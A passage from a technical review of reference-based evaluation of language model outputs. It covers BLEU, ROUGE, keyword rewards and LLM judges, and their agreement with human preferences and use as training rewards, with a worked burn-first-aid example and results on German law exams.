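| 3 | the same and o4-mini |
| 4 | the same and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
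| 5 | the same and Qwen-Max |
| 6 | the same and GPT-4o |

Only the sets of four or more references included Claude, one of the two best models as a single reference. Claude's reference alone already gave over 72% agreement, so the other four references added at most about 2 points, or about 20 of the 889 pairs. Part of the rise may therefore come from adding a better reference rather than more references.

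The extra references also reduce the length problem. BLEU calculates its brevity penalty from the reference nearest in length to the response, so one very long answer does little harm when shorter ones are available. The researchers could have separated these effects by using every pair of the six models as references, then every group of three, and so on, and averaging the results for each group size.

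### Why BLEU did better here than in earlier tests

Chang and colleagues credit strong references for BLEU's agreement with human judgments, and their results support this. Agreement fell by more than 11 points when Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote the reference instead of Claude. The other explanations below are inferences from the study's design and earlier results.

The references were probably better than nearly all the responses, because the votes date from 2023 and the best reference models came out in 2024 and 2025. Poor references had limited the metrics on summaries, but they were therefore probably much less of a problem here.

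The responses were also much longer than the chatbot replies of 2016. When a reply has ten words, one accidental match makes a large difference. If n-grams matched independently with probability p, chance alone would make the precision of a response with n of them vary by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.3, this is 0.14 for ten n-grams and 0.03 for 200. Neighboring n-grams don't match independently, so the real noise is larger, but it still shrinks as responses get longer.

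Comparing two responses to the same prompt also helps, because it removes differences in difficulty between prompts. But neither this nor greater length alone can explain the result. Xu and colleagues also compared pairs of paragraph-long answers to the same question, and ROUGE barely beat chance on most of them.

How much the two responses differ in quality may matter most. Chatbot Arena in 2023 matched strong models with weak ones, so many pairs must have had an obvious winner, whereas both summaries in the Reddit comparisons came from the same model. Removing ties also made the task easier, because it excluded many pairs that people found hard to separate. If BLEU agreed with people on 80% of pairs with a clear difference in quality and 55% of close ones, and three quarters of the pairs were clear, its overall agreement would be about 74%, even though it did little better than chance on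 the close pairs.

Style may also have contributed. The references came from chat assistants that share habits such as using headings, lists and an introductory sentence. If the better models of 2023 already wrote this way and the weaker ones did not, the winning responses could have scored higher on BLEU partly because of their layout. Recomputing the scores with the formatting removed from all the texts would show how much layout matters.

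Assistant developers today usually want to compare two strong versions whose responses may differ only slightly in quality. Chang and colleagues did not test BLEU on such pairs. Their method also requires references from a model at least as good as the ones being compared, and there may be no such model for the best assistants.

### BLEU as a training reward

Chang and colleagues went on to train models with BLEU as the reward. The earlier attempt to select summaries by ROUGE had eventually made them worse, so this could easily have failed. They used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, and each response gets a reward r. The training then makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage,

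$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the advantage, so it does no harm that even good responses have low BLEU scores.

The researchers started from models with little or no training as assistants. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, they chose the 5,000 on which a model's first responses had the lowest BLEU scores. The references came with the dataset, and people had written almost half of those in the pool. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, where GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses. Fine-tuning means training the model to reproduce the references word by word.

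| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Fine-tuning, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward from the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The BLEU reward improved all three models, and the random reward did not, so the gains do not come from GRPO alone. On Qwen2.5-7B, training with BLEU scored only 1.3 points lower than training with the reward model. But with the same number of training steps, fine-tuning did slightly better than BLEU on this model and clearly better on Qwen2.5-3B. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having good references, however the model learns from them.

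Reference length also mattered in training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.6 when trained with Gemini's references, almost the same as before training, and 42.4 when trained with Claude's. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 in training, so it could not match their usual length.

Two people also compared how the BLEU and reward model versions of Qwen2.5-7B responded to 120 prompts. Both were co-authors of the paper, but they had not set up the test or seen the responses before, and they did not know which version had written which. One judged the BLEU version better or tied in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. The second judge preferred the reward model version in the other 57 pairs, so the BLEU version lost more often than it won if that judge called more than six ties. On the 63 pairs where both expressed a preference, Cohen's kappa was only 0.34. The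 test makes a large gap between the two versions unlikely, but it could easily miss a moderate one.

### Results from other teams

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that metrics and reward models do the same job, since both score the quality of a text. Yet fewer than 10% of the citations in either field go to the other. In one of Gehrmann's tests, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022 chose the better of two English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, though it did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. It can therefore be worthwhile to test an old metric alongside the latest reward models, as Chang and colleagues did.

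Gehrmann also describes how models trained with overlap scores as rewards in the 2010s learned to produce text that scored well but did not read fluently. Chang and colleagues report no such problem and credit stronger starting models, better references and better training methods. A model that already writes fluently depends less on stringing together matching phrases to get a reward.

Later comparisons were less favorable to BLEU. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) tested two of the BLEU-trained models on chat and creative writing. The Qwen2.5-7B version averaged 19.7, compared with 30.2 for a version of the same model trained with a reward model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 11.6 and 24.0. However, the competing versions also had different training data and learned to plan each response before writing it.

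Starting from models that were already good assistants, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, found that overlap rewards did harm. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 2.62 |
| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 2.47 |
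| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.74 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.59 | 2.57 |

The references included Reddit answers and texts by an older OpenAI model. Fine-tuning on them lowered the ratings sharply, so they were probably worse than what the models could already write. That would explain much of the conflict with *BLEUBERI*, where the starting models had more to learn from their references. It cannot be the whole explanation, because PrefBERT, a small model trained on quality ratings, also compares each response with the reference, and it improved both models. The weak references evidently still contained useful information that ROUGE-L and BERTScore did not capture.

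Training a model on a metric can also make that metric a poor test of the model. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR as rewards for answering spoken questions. Training on each metric gave the best result on that metric, usually with worse results on the others. Training on BLEU gave the best average, but an average of overlap scores cannot show whether the answers were good.

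Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, included ROUGE-L in a reward for answering medical questions and trained three versions of a model: one on responses with above-average rewards, one on responses with below-average rewards, and one on both. On one of the two test sets, ROUGE-L ranked the three in the opposite order to an LLM judge. The version with the highest ROUGE-L (0.194) got the judge's lowest grade (0.544), and the version with the lowest ROUGE-L (0.147) got the highest grade (0.783). Three versions are too few to establish a pattern, but on the other test set the judge also gave its lowest grade to the version with the highest ROUGE-L.

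### Checking key points instead of the whole text

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a reward called RLVRR, which checks only for selected parts of the reference. A language model lists the key points that a response must address, then picks keywords of one or two words from the reference for each point. Together, the keywords make up about 15% of the reference.

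Let K_z be the list of keywords for one point as they occur in the reference, and K_y the list of those that occur in the response. Both lists keep the order and any repetitions. With M key points, the content reward is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{LCS(K_z^m, K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|,\ |K_y^m|)}$$

This applies the longest common subsequence from ROUGE-L to keywords only. Words such as "the" and "it" no longer count unless the model picks them as keywords, and repeating a keyword too often lowers the score. When there are several references, each key point gets its highest score across them. For the second part of the reward, a language model writes short programs that check style features such as length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the two parts.

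The burn example from the section on long answers shows what this changes. Suppose the model extracts four key points from the doctor's reference, with "running water" and "20 minutes" as keywords for the first, and "ice", "cling film" and "doctor" for the other three. The scores for content would be:

| Answer | Good advice? | ROUGE-L | Keyword score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference without the word "not" | no | 0.98 | 1.00 |
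| The reference with "2 minutes" instead of "20 minutes" | no | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| The same advice in different words | yes | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Instructions for baking bread | no | 0.38 | 0 |

Keywords remove accidental matches, so the bread instructions now score below the good paraphrase, and the wrong number lowers the score more than before. But the answer that recommends ice gets full marks unless the model also picks "not" as a keyword. Keywords don't solve the problem of different wording either. The paraphrase still scores badly because it uses "plastic film" and "medical help" where the reference has "cling film" and "doctor".

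Jiang and colleagues compared RLVRR with other ways of training the same models, including their own version of the BLEU reward. The table gives averages over five benchmarks for open-ended responses. These benchmarks differ from those Chang and colleagues used, so the two sets of averages are not comparable.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
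| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

This independent test confirms that training on BLEU can improve a model a great deal, but on Qwen2.5-7B it scored 5.7 points lower than training with a reward model. The choice of prompts may explain part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues drew their 10,000 training prompts at random, while Chang and colleagues chose prompts with low initial BLEU scores. In a smaller experiment by Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B trained on BLEU averaged 45.3 with low-scoring prompts and 40.7 with random ones.

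BLEU's speed is a modest advantage in training. Chang and colleagues found that it can score a response up to 48 times as fast as the 8B reward model. But when Jiang and colleagues timed whole training steps, steps with BLEU were only about 7% faster than steps with a reward model, presumably because generating the responses takes most of the time.

Jiang and colleagues also tested RLVRR with parts removed, using Qwen2.5-3B. Without the style checks, the average fell from 31.1 to 28.3, still well above BLEU's 23.8. Choosing the keywords at random instead of by importance lowered it to 27.0. The largest drop came when they rewarded the share of keywords present and ignored order and repetition. The average fell to 17.8 because the model learned to write very long responses that mentioned as many keywords as possible. Using one reference instead of three lowered the average only slightly, to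 30.7.

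## Human-written references for instructions

BLEU, ROUGE and the keyword reward all compare strings of words. A language model judge may be able to use more of the information in the same reference. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a human-written answer helps a language model identify which of two responses people prefer.

### Preferences for 1,752 pairs

HREF is a benchmark of 4,258 instructions in 11 categories, from brainstorming to reasoning about tables of numbers. People wrote all the instructions and an answer to each one. To decide how to score responses, the researchers first compared several methods on 438 instructions from the same categories.

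For each of these instructions, they took responses from four of 32 language models and paired each with a response from Llama 3.1 405B. Two of the four were longer than Llama's response and two were shorter, so a method could gain little by favoring long responses. Sixteen annotators supplied four judgments per pair and could call a tie. The annotators did not see the human answer, so its wording could not influence them.

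The researchers compared each method's choice with the most common choice among three annotators, repeated this for every group of three, and averaged the results. They also checked how often the fourth annotator agreed with the other three. The table gives agreement rates in percent. "Embeddings" means choosing the response whose RoBERTa embedding is closer to that of the human answer. The judge is Llama 3.1 70B.

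| Category | ROUGE | Embeddings | Judge alone | Judge with human answer | Fourth annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 52.4 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Open questions | 57.3 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.5 |
| Closed questions | 70.3 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 73.0 | 71.9 |
| Extraction | 65.0 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| Generation | 58.0 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 66.3 |
| Rewriting | 70.4 | 64.8 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 69.9 |
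| Summarization | 55.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Classification | 50.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Fact checking | 70.3 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| Combining documents | 61.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| Numerical data | 61.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| All | 60.3 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 67.9 | 67.0 |

For each category, Lyu and colleagues chose the best of three methods: embeddings, the judge alone, and the judge with the human answer. Embeddings were best only for open questions and fact checking. In brainstorming, where the one-to-many problem is severe, embeddings did barely better than random choice, which scored 46.3%.

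ROUGE did better than its reputation suggests. It scored 60.3% overall, slightly above the 59.4% for GPT-4 judging without a reference. It also beat Llama judging alone on closed questions, where the prompt supplies a passage containing the answer.

### Where the 3.2 points come from

The paper reports that human answers improve agreement by up to 3.2%, a difference found in two comparisons. GPT-4's agreement rose from 59.4% to 62.6% when it was given the human answers. Llama 70B alone scored 66.2%, and combining the best methods for each category scored 69.4%.

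In the second comparison, giving Llama the human answer in every category accounts for 1.7 points of the improvement. The other 1.5 come from switching methods between categories. That second figure is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the methods on the same pairs they used to measure the improvement. If three equally good methods had independent chance errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best-scoring one would, on average, look 1.7 points better than it was. Errors of that size are plausible with only about 160 pairs per category.

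The benefit also depended on the judge. GPT-4 Turbo gained 1.6 points, but the smallest Llama judge lost 1.9. The prompt mattered about as much as the reference. In a separate comparison, removing two worked examples from Llama 70B's prompt lowered its agreement by 2.8 points.

For Llama 70B, the human answer raised agreement in seven categories, by 4.8 points on average, and lowered it in the other four. The largest gains came on closed questions and numerical data, where a reference can show which answer is correct. But agreement also rose by 6.2 points in generation, which includes requests such as "Write a poem about tacos." A human poem may show a suitable length and tone, even though it can't establish whether another poem is correct. Including the human answers did reduce Llama's bias towards longer responses.

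*RAVEL* (2026) also found that references helped with writing. Its researchers compared a judge's preferences with those of 36 expert annotators, then removed parts of the judge's instructions. A high-quality reference contributed more to agreement than the scoring rubric did.

### Weak models that win open questions

After choosing the methods, Lyu and colleagues used them to compare 37 models with Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows the win rates, in percent, of some of these models. For open questions, they used embeddings to decide which model won.

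| Model | Open questions | All categories |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B before preference training | 95.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT4All 13B | 90.2 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.3 | 49.8 |
| Dolly 12B | 75.5 | 8.6 |
| Mistral Large | 58.8 | 47.6 |
| Tulu 3 70B after preference training | 56.9 | 42.8 |

GPT4All and Dolly are among the weakest models compared, but on open questions they beat the far larger Mistral Large most of the time. The paper treats Mistral Large's low result as a weakness in this category, but the scoring method is a more likely explanation. In the earlier test, always choosing the shorter response agreed with people on 61.6% of open questions, slightly more often than embeddings did. Embeddings may therefore have worked by favoring short responses that resembled short human answers. A model that always answers briefly could win this way without being more accurate.

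Embedding scores also determined the winners in the fact-checking category, where GPT4All won only 5.1% of the time. The method therefore doesn't favor weak models in every category, but its 60.5% agreement with people was too low to justify trusting it to rank models on open questions.

### How a judge uses the reference

HREF's prompt contains the instruction, two responses, the human answer and five questions for the judge. Three of the questions direct the judge to the human answer when checking whether a response follows the instruction, whether its language is natural, and whether its facts, especially the numbers, are right. The other two concern helpfulness and personal taste. The judge replies only with "A", "B" or "tie".

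In the burn example, suppose response A copies the doctor's answer but says "2 minutes" instead of "20 minutes", while response B gives the right advice in different words.

1. The judge reads the question and establishes that the person needs first aid for a burn.
2. It finds the main facts in the doctor's answer: 20 minutes under running water, no ice, a loose cover, and a doctor if the burn blisters.
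3. It looks for these facts in each response, whatever the wording. "Twenty minutes" under "a cool tap" agrees with the doctor, but "2 minutes" does not.
4. It considers anything the doctor didn't mention. If B also suggests taking off rings, the judge has to decide from its own knowledge whether this is good advice.
5. It chooses B, although ROUGE-L gave A 0.96 and B only 0.35.

Since the judge returns only its verdict, HREF's results don't reveal whether it really followed such steps.

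A different prompt can make the reference the only acceptable answer again. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) instructs the judge to accept a response only if its final answer means the same as the reference, and to use no outside knowledge. This makes sense when a question has one right answer. But if the reference declines an invitation to see a film, a judge following this prompt should reject a reply that accepts the invitation, just as an overlap score would.

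### RADE, an earlier version for dialogue

RADE, the 2023 model by Shi, Sun and colleagues that rates both a chatbot's reply and the reference, learned from human ratings how to use the reference. If s_h and s_a are the ratings it predicts for the reference and the reply, part of its training minimizes

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_h}+e^{s_a}}$$

but only for examples where people rated the reply higher than the reference. The model therefore learns that a reply can be better than the reference, which an overlap score cannot express. Removing this part of the training lowered RADE's Pearson correlations with human ratings by 0.06 to 0.10.

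The table compares these correlations with those of other metrics on three kinds of conversation. GRADE is a trained metric that uses no reference.

| Metric | Casual chat | Emotional situations | Assigned characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| GRADE | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| RADE, general training only | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
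| RADE, also trained on these datasets | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Shi, Sun and colleagues think the reference helps RADE handle unfamiliar kinds of conversation, and GRADE's sharp drop in the last column fits this. But RADE's general training also included 54,438 examples from many sources, which could also help. The researchers tested the importance of other parts of the model by removing them, but they didn't do this with the reference, so its contribution remains unclear.

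The ratings also favored RADE because annotators saw the reference and its score, and used them as a benchmark. On two older datasets that RADE had not trained on, its correlations were 0.48 and 0.45, compared with 0.41 and 0.44 for USR, a metric that uses no references, so RADE's advantage was small on the second dataset.

### Do human answers contain different information?

Lyu and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as references. All four judges agreed with people more often when they had the human answers. ROUGE and embeddings did better with the model's answers, which fits BLEU's success with model-written references on Chatbot Arena. The researchers explain that models write more like each other than like people, so a model's answer is easier to match.

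They conclude that human answers offer an "orthogonal perspective", meaning information that model answers lack. In a further test, the judges strongly preferred model responses to the human answers in direct comparisons. Yet using those same human answers as references made their verdicts on other responses more accurate, so a text can evidently be a useful reference even if the judge dislikes its style.

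However, the human answers may simply have contained fewer mistakes than those of the one model tested. One could test whether the two kinds of answer contain different information by giving the judge both and checking whether agreement is higher than with either alone.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* that correctness matters. They had people edit GPT-4o's answers, then used the edited answers as references for a test designed to mislead judges. When the edited answers replaced the originals, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1's from 86.7% to 88.6%. The improvement for GPT-4o is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists its accuracy on the same dataset as 88.9% with its own answers.

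### Penalizing good responses that differ

A reference can also lead a judge to reject a good response for taking a different approach. Shi, Liu and colleagues tested several prompts that bear on this risk. GPT-4o wrote the references. The table shows how often the judges chose the response people preferred, averaged over five datasets.

| Prompt | 11 open models as judges | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
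| The researchers' prompt without a reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| HREF's prompt without a reference | 72.5% | 83.2% |
| HREF's prompt with a reference | 74.8% | 84.8% |
| Use the reference as an example of a good response | 79.1% | 87.6% |
| Choose the response more similar to the reference | 77.7% | 84.6% |

The open models improved even when the prompt told them only to look for similarity. Most of them were weaker than GPT-4o, so its answer could supply knowledge they lacked. GPT-4o did worse when told to look for similarity to its own answers than when it had no reference. Its largest drop was on HREF's instructions, from 92.8% to 88.8%. A capable judge would do worse if it started rejecting good responses that differed from the reference, but the results don't separate such mistakes from others.

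Even the most accurate prompt discourages content that goes beyond the reference. This may suit instructions that ask for a short answer, but it would penalize the extra detail that raters liked in Sabiá-3's answers about the ocean. A judge could still prefer a response that is better than the reference, but the instruction against additions would make that harder.

The same study used references to train models. It first trained Llama 3 8B to reproduce answers by DeepSeek-V3, then trained it further on its own responses, ranked in different ways. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 judges responses, ranking by ROUGE raised the model's score from 53.9 to 56.4. When the model itself ranked the responses, the score reached 67.5 without the references and 73.1 with them. With the same references, a model judge can therefore make much better use of the information in them than ROUGE can.

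### Ignoring the reference

A judge may also rely on its own knowledge instead of the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges on factual questions by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. The judges were supposed to accept a response only if it matched the reference they were given. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges often rejected responses that agreed with the replacement.

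In ordinary use, a judge that ignores a wrong reference may reach a better verdict. Ignoring the reference becomes a problem when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, for instance because a fact has changed since the judge was trained. Letting the judge write its own reference does not solve this. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that a judge confident in its own wrong answer may use it to reject a correct response.

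## Law exams and other tasks with constrained answers

Language model judges make better use of a reference answer than overlap scores do, but on some tasks a simple count of shared words already tracks human grades closely. The clearest example so far is the German law exam. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models solve exam cases, in which the candidate reads a story and works out its legal consequences. People also solved 15 of the cases, some with help from AI.

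For each of these 15 cases, the researchers picked one solution by a person working alone, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. Three graders marked each solution out of 100 without knowing its source. The table shows Pearson correlations between the average mark and each score, with the number of solutions in brackets.

| Score | Written by people | Written by models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
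| BLEU | 0.70 (30) | 0.70 (15) | 0.70 (45) |
| ROUGE | 0.67 (30) | 0.68 (15) | 0.68 (45) |
| METEOR | 0.71 (30) | 0.78 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| BERTScore | – | 0.59 (15) | 0.59 (15) |
| MoverScore | 0.87 (7) | 0.85 (15) | 0.85 (22) |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.53 (7) | −0.01 (15) | 0.32 (22) |

These correlations are far higher than those for medical answers or chat, and not far below the highest possible value. The three graders' marks for a solution typically spanned 24 points, and the reliability of their average was 0.84, so even a perfect metric could reach a correlation of only about √0.84, or 0.92.

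MoverScore uses embeddings and has the highest correlation in the table, so these results don't show that word overlap beats embeddings. The 0.32 for sentence embeddings comes from only 22 solutions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.65. Sentence embeddings may still have a disadvantage, because they mainly capture a text's topic and all solutions to a case have the same topic. Many embedding models also process only the first few hundred words, while the language models' solutions averaged between 691 and 2,355 words.

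### Why the right words belong to the right answer

German law students learn to argue in four steps. They name the legal rule that might apply, define its elements, compare each element with the facts, and state the result. Graders give marks for each step, so a correct result alone earns little. A solution therefore has to cite specific sections of the law, and the definitions use terms that lawyers don't replace with synonyms.

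Suppose A cuts the lock on B's parked bicycle and rides away. An invented reference for part of the solution might read: "Taking means breaking another person's custody and establishing new custody. B kept custody of the locked bicycle, and A broke it by riding away. A is guilty of theft under section 242." The table shows ROUGE-L scores for three answers, computed with the same settings as in the burn example.

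| Answer | Correct? | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| To take something is to break another person's custody and establish new custody. B still had custody of the parked bicycle, which A ended by cycling off. This is theft under section 242. | yes | 18 | 0.55 |
| Damage means impairing an object's substance or its usefulness. A cut the lock of the bicycle and so made it useless. A is guilty of criminal damage under section 303. | no, misses the theft | 12 | 0.39 |
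| The reference with "not guilty" instead of "guilty" | no | 32 | 0.98 |

In the burn example, the good answer scored lower than instructions for baking bread. On the law question, the good answer scores higher than the one that applies the wrong rule, because any definition of taking has to mention custody, so the good answer shares that wording with the reference answer. But an answer that reverses the verdict still scores almost 1.

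Nagl and colleagues also propose that the fixed structure and shared citations explain their result, but they did not test this, for instance by rescoring the answers without the citations. Their own data suggest that fixed terms are not enough for overlap scores to track grades. The 12 models also answered 531 short legal questions with a yes or no and a brief reason. The language model GPT-5.4-mini graded these answers, and its grades correlated at only 0.13 with BLEU, 0.25 with ROUGE and 0.28 with METEOR.

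The short questions come from the same field of law and need much of the same vocabulary, but the most common error was a wrong yes or no, which an answer can give even when it uses all the right terms. A long case solution has dozens of parts that a candidate can include or leave out, so overlap works as a rough count of how many the answer includes, much as it did for the DUC summaries.

### A shared reference and the effect of length

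The graders' marking scheme was based on the same reference solution that the metrics used, so some correlation was bound to appear. The scheme did not require the same wording, and the judge's version explicitly allowed equal marks for a well-argued alternative. Even so, these correlations measure how well overlap predicts marks given with a reference, which may differ from how well it would predict the opinion of a lawyer who had never seen one.

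BLEU scores may also reflect length. On the 15 cases, the 12 models' published average BLEU scores and word counts have a Pearson correlation of 0.96. On 581 further cases from a law journal, ranking the models by BLEU gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by length. The references are probably longer than most of the models' solutions, so BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the scores of the shorter ones.

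Longer solutions can be better because they have room for more legal issues. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest solutions to the 15 cases and came only fifth in the judge's ranking, while Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an average of 1,422 words. Ranking the models by length alone has a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the judge's ranking, the same as ranking them by METEOR. BLEU reaches 0.69 and ROUGE 0.88, so ROUGE must measure something besides length.

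Nagl and colleagues report that adjusting for length weakens the correlations with the human marks but does not remove them. They give no figures, so it is unclear how much of BLEU's 0.70 correlation would remain.

### Weaker correlations within groups

With 45 solutions, the 95% confidence interval for BLEU's correlation runs from about 0.51 to 0.82. This interval is too narrow, because the solutions cover only 15 cases and solutions to the same case share a reference. Four of the 15 model-written solutions come from Llama 4 and Qwen3-235B, two from each, and these systems received the lowest human marks. Both tend to write short solutions with very low BLEU scores, so these four may account for much of the correlation among the model-written solutions.

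The larger sets of solutions have marks only from the judge, whose marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the graders' averages on the 45 solutions. These are the Pearson correlations with its marks:

| Score | People alone (65) | People with AI (155) | Models, same 15 cases (180) | Models, journal cases (6,959) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
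| METEOR | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The correlations for solutions by people are much lower than in the earlier table. The judge's errors explain some of the drop. If they were unrelated to overlap, a correlation of 0.70 with the human marks would become 0.70 × 0.76, or 0.53, with the judge's marks, but BLEU's correlations are well below that, at 0.35 and 0.27. The earlier table also combines people who worked alone with people who used AI, who had both better marks and higher BLEU scores. But a rough calculation from the group averages suggests that separating the two groups would lower the 0.70 only to about 0.67.

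The two remaining explanations are that the 30 solutions written by people gave an unusually high correlation by chance, or that the judge gives less credit than people do for resembling the reference. Nagl and colleagues favor the second. Across the 45 solutions, the judge's mark tended to be lower relative to the human mark when overlap was higher (correlations of −0.43 to −0.54). However, a judge that avoids very high and very low marks would produce the same pattern. This judge's averages for the 12 models range from 38 to 69, while the human averages range from 20 to 78, although people marked only one or two solutions per model.

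Overlap therefore does correlate with the quality of these solutions, but the correlation for a new set is probably closer to 0.5 than to 0.7.

### Restaurant searches with the content decided in advance

In some dialogue systems, one component selects the content of a message and another puts it into words. The first might produce "inform(food = Chinese)", which the second turns into "I am looking for a Chinese restaurant." Liu and colleagues predicted that BLEU would work better for this second step than for open chat, because the step resembles translation.

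In *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction on two collections of restaurant dialogues. DSTC2 has one reference for each instruction, and Restaurants has two. From each collection they took 20 instructions with five sentences apiece, four generated by simple systems and one from the collection itself. Eighteen people rated how appropriate the sentences were, and the researchers kept the ratings from the 11 who agreed reasonably well with one another.

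| Score | DSTC2, Spearman | DSTC2, Pearson | Restaurants, Spearman | Restaurants, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | −0.32 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| BLEU-4 | −0.32 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| METEOR | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Vector extrema | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Other half of the raters | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

METEOR and ROUGE-L correlate much better with human judgments here than on Twitter, where their correlations were close to zero. The comparison somewhat overstates their improvement, because the fifth sentence for each instruction came from the references and so automatically scored 1.

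Oddly, BLEU's Pearson correlations on DSTC2 are clearly positive while its Spearman correlations are clearly negative. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the single reference, but METEOR and ROUGE-L used the same single reference and had positive correlations on both measures. A more likely cause is that many sentences matched their reference exactly. Some BLEU software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which can give perfect matches very slightly different scores. Those differences would be enough to disturb Spearman's ranking, and they would also explain why BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 have nearly the same Spearman correlation.

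The task was also very easy. Most sentences got the top rating of 5, so a few clearly bad ones probably produced most of the Pearson correlations. One of the four systems picked a random training sentence written for the same kind of instruction, and it reached a BLEU-4 of 0.81 on DSTC2, compared with 0.87 for the best system.

The paper also concludes that a second reference helps. For METEOR and ROUGE-L, the Spearman correlations are slightly higher on Restaurants, but the Pearson correlations are lower. Each collection has 100 sentences and the text comes from two different sources, so neither difference is much evidence about the effect of the number of references. The prediction by Liu and colleagues holds for METEOR and ROUGE-L, but the evidence is poor for BLEU, which is the score they made the prediction about.

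### Short answers hidden in longer ones

Overlap scores should work even better on questions with a single short answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* tested this with 36 language models on 15 benchmarks. The models were told to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A program extracted the text after those words and compared it with the reference, using exact match for multiple-choice questions, ROUGE-L for questions about a passage, and, for mathematics, a tool that recognizes equivalent expressions.

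The researchers treated a large language model's verdicts as correct, after checking that they matched 97.5% of 3,212 human judgments. They also trained a small language model to judge whether an answer is correct, and named it after the paper. The table shows the percentage of verdicts each method got right.

| Benchmark | Matching | Small trained model | Same verdict for every answer (estimate) |
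|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 94.4 | 98.8 | 73.6 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 88.1 | 98.5 | 62.1 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 72.3 | 89.3 | 53.5 |
| GPQA, difficult multiple choice | 68.0 | 93.5 | 68.0 |
| CoQA, a conversation about a passage | 67.0 | 88.2 | 76.5 |

The last column is inferred from the paper's BLEURT results. Two versions of BLEURT had nearly identical accuracy on every benchmark, probably because both rejected almost every answer. If so, their accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. On CoQA, accepting every answer would then have been right more often than matching.

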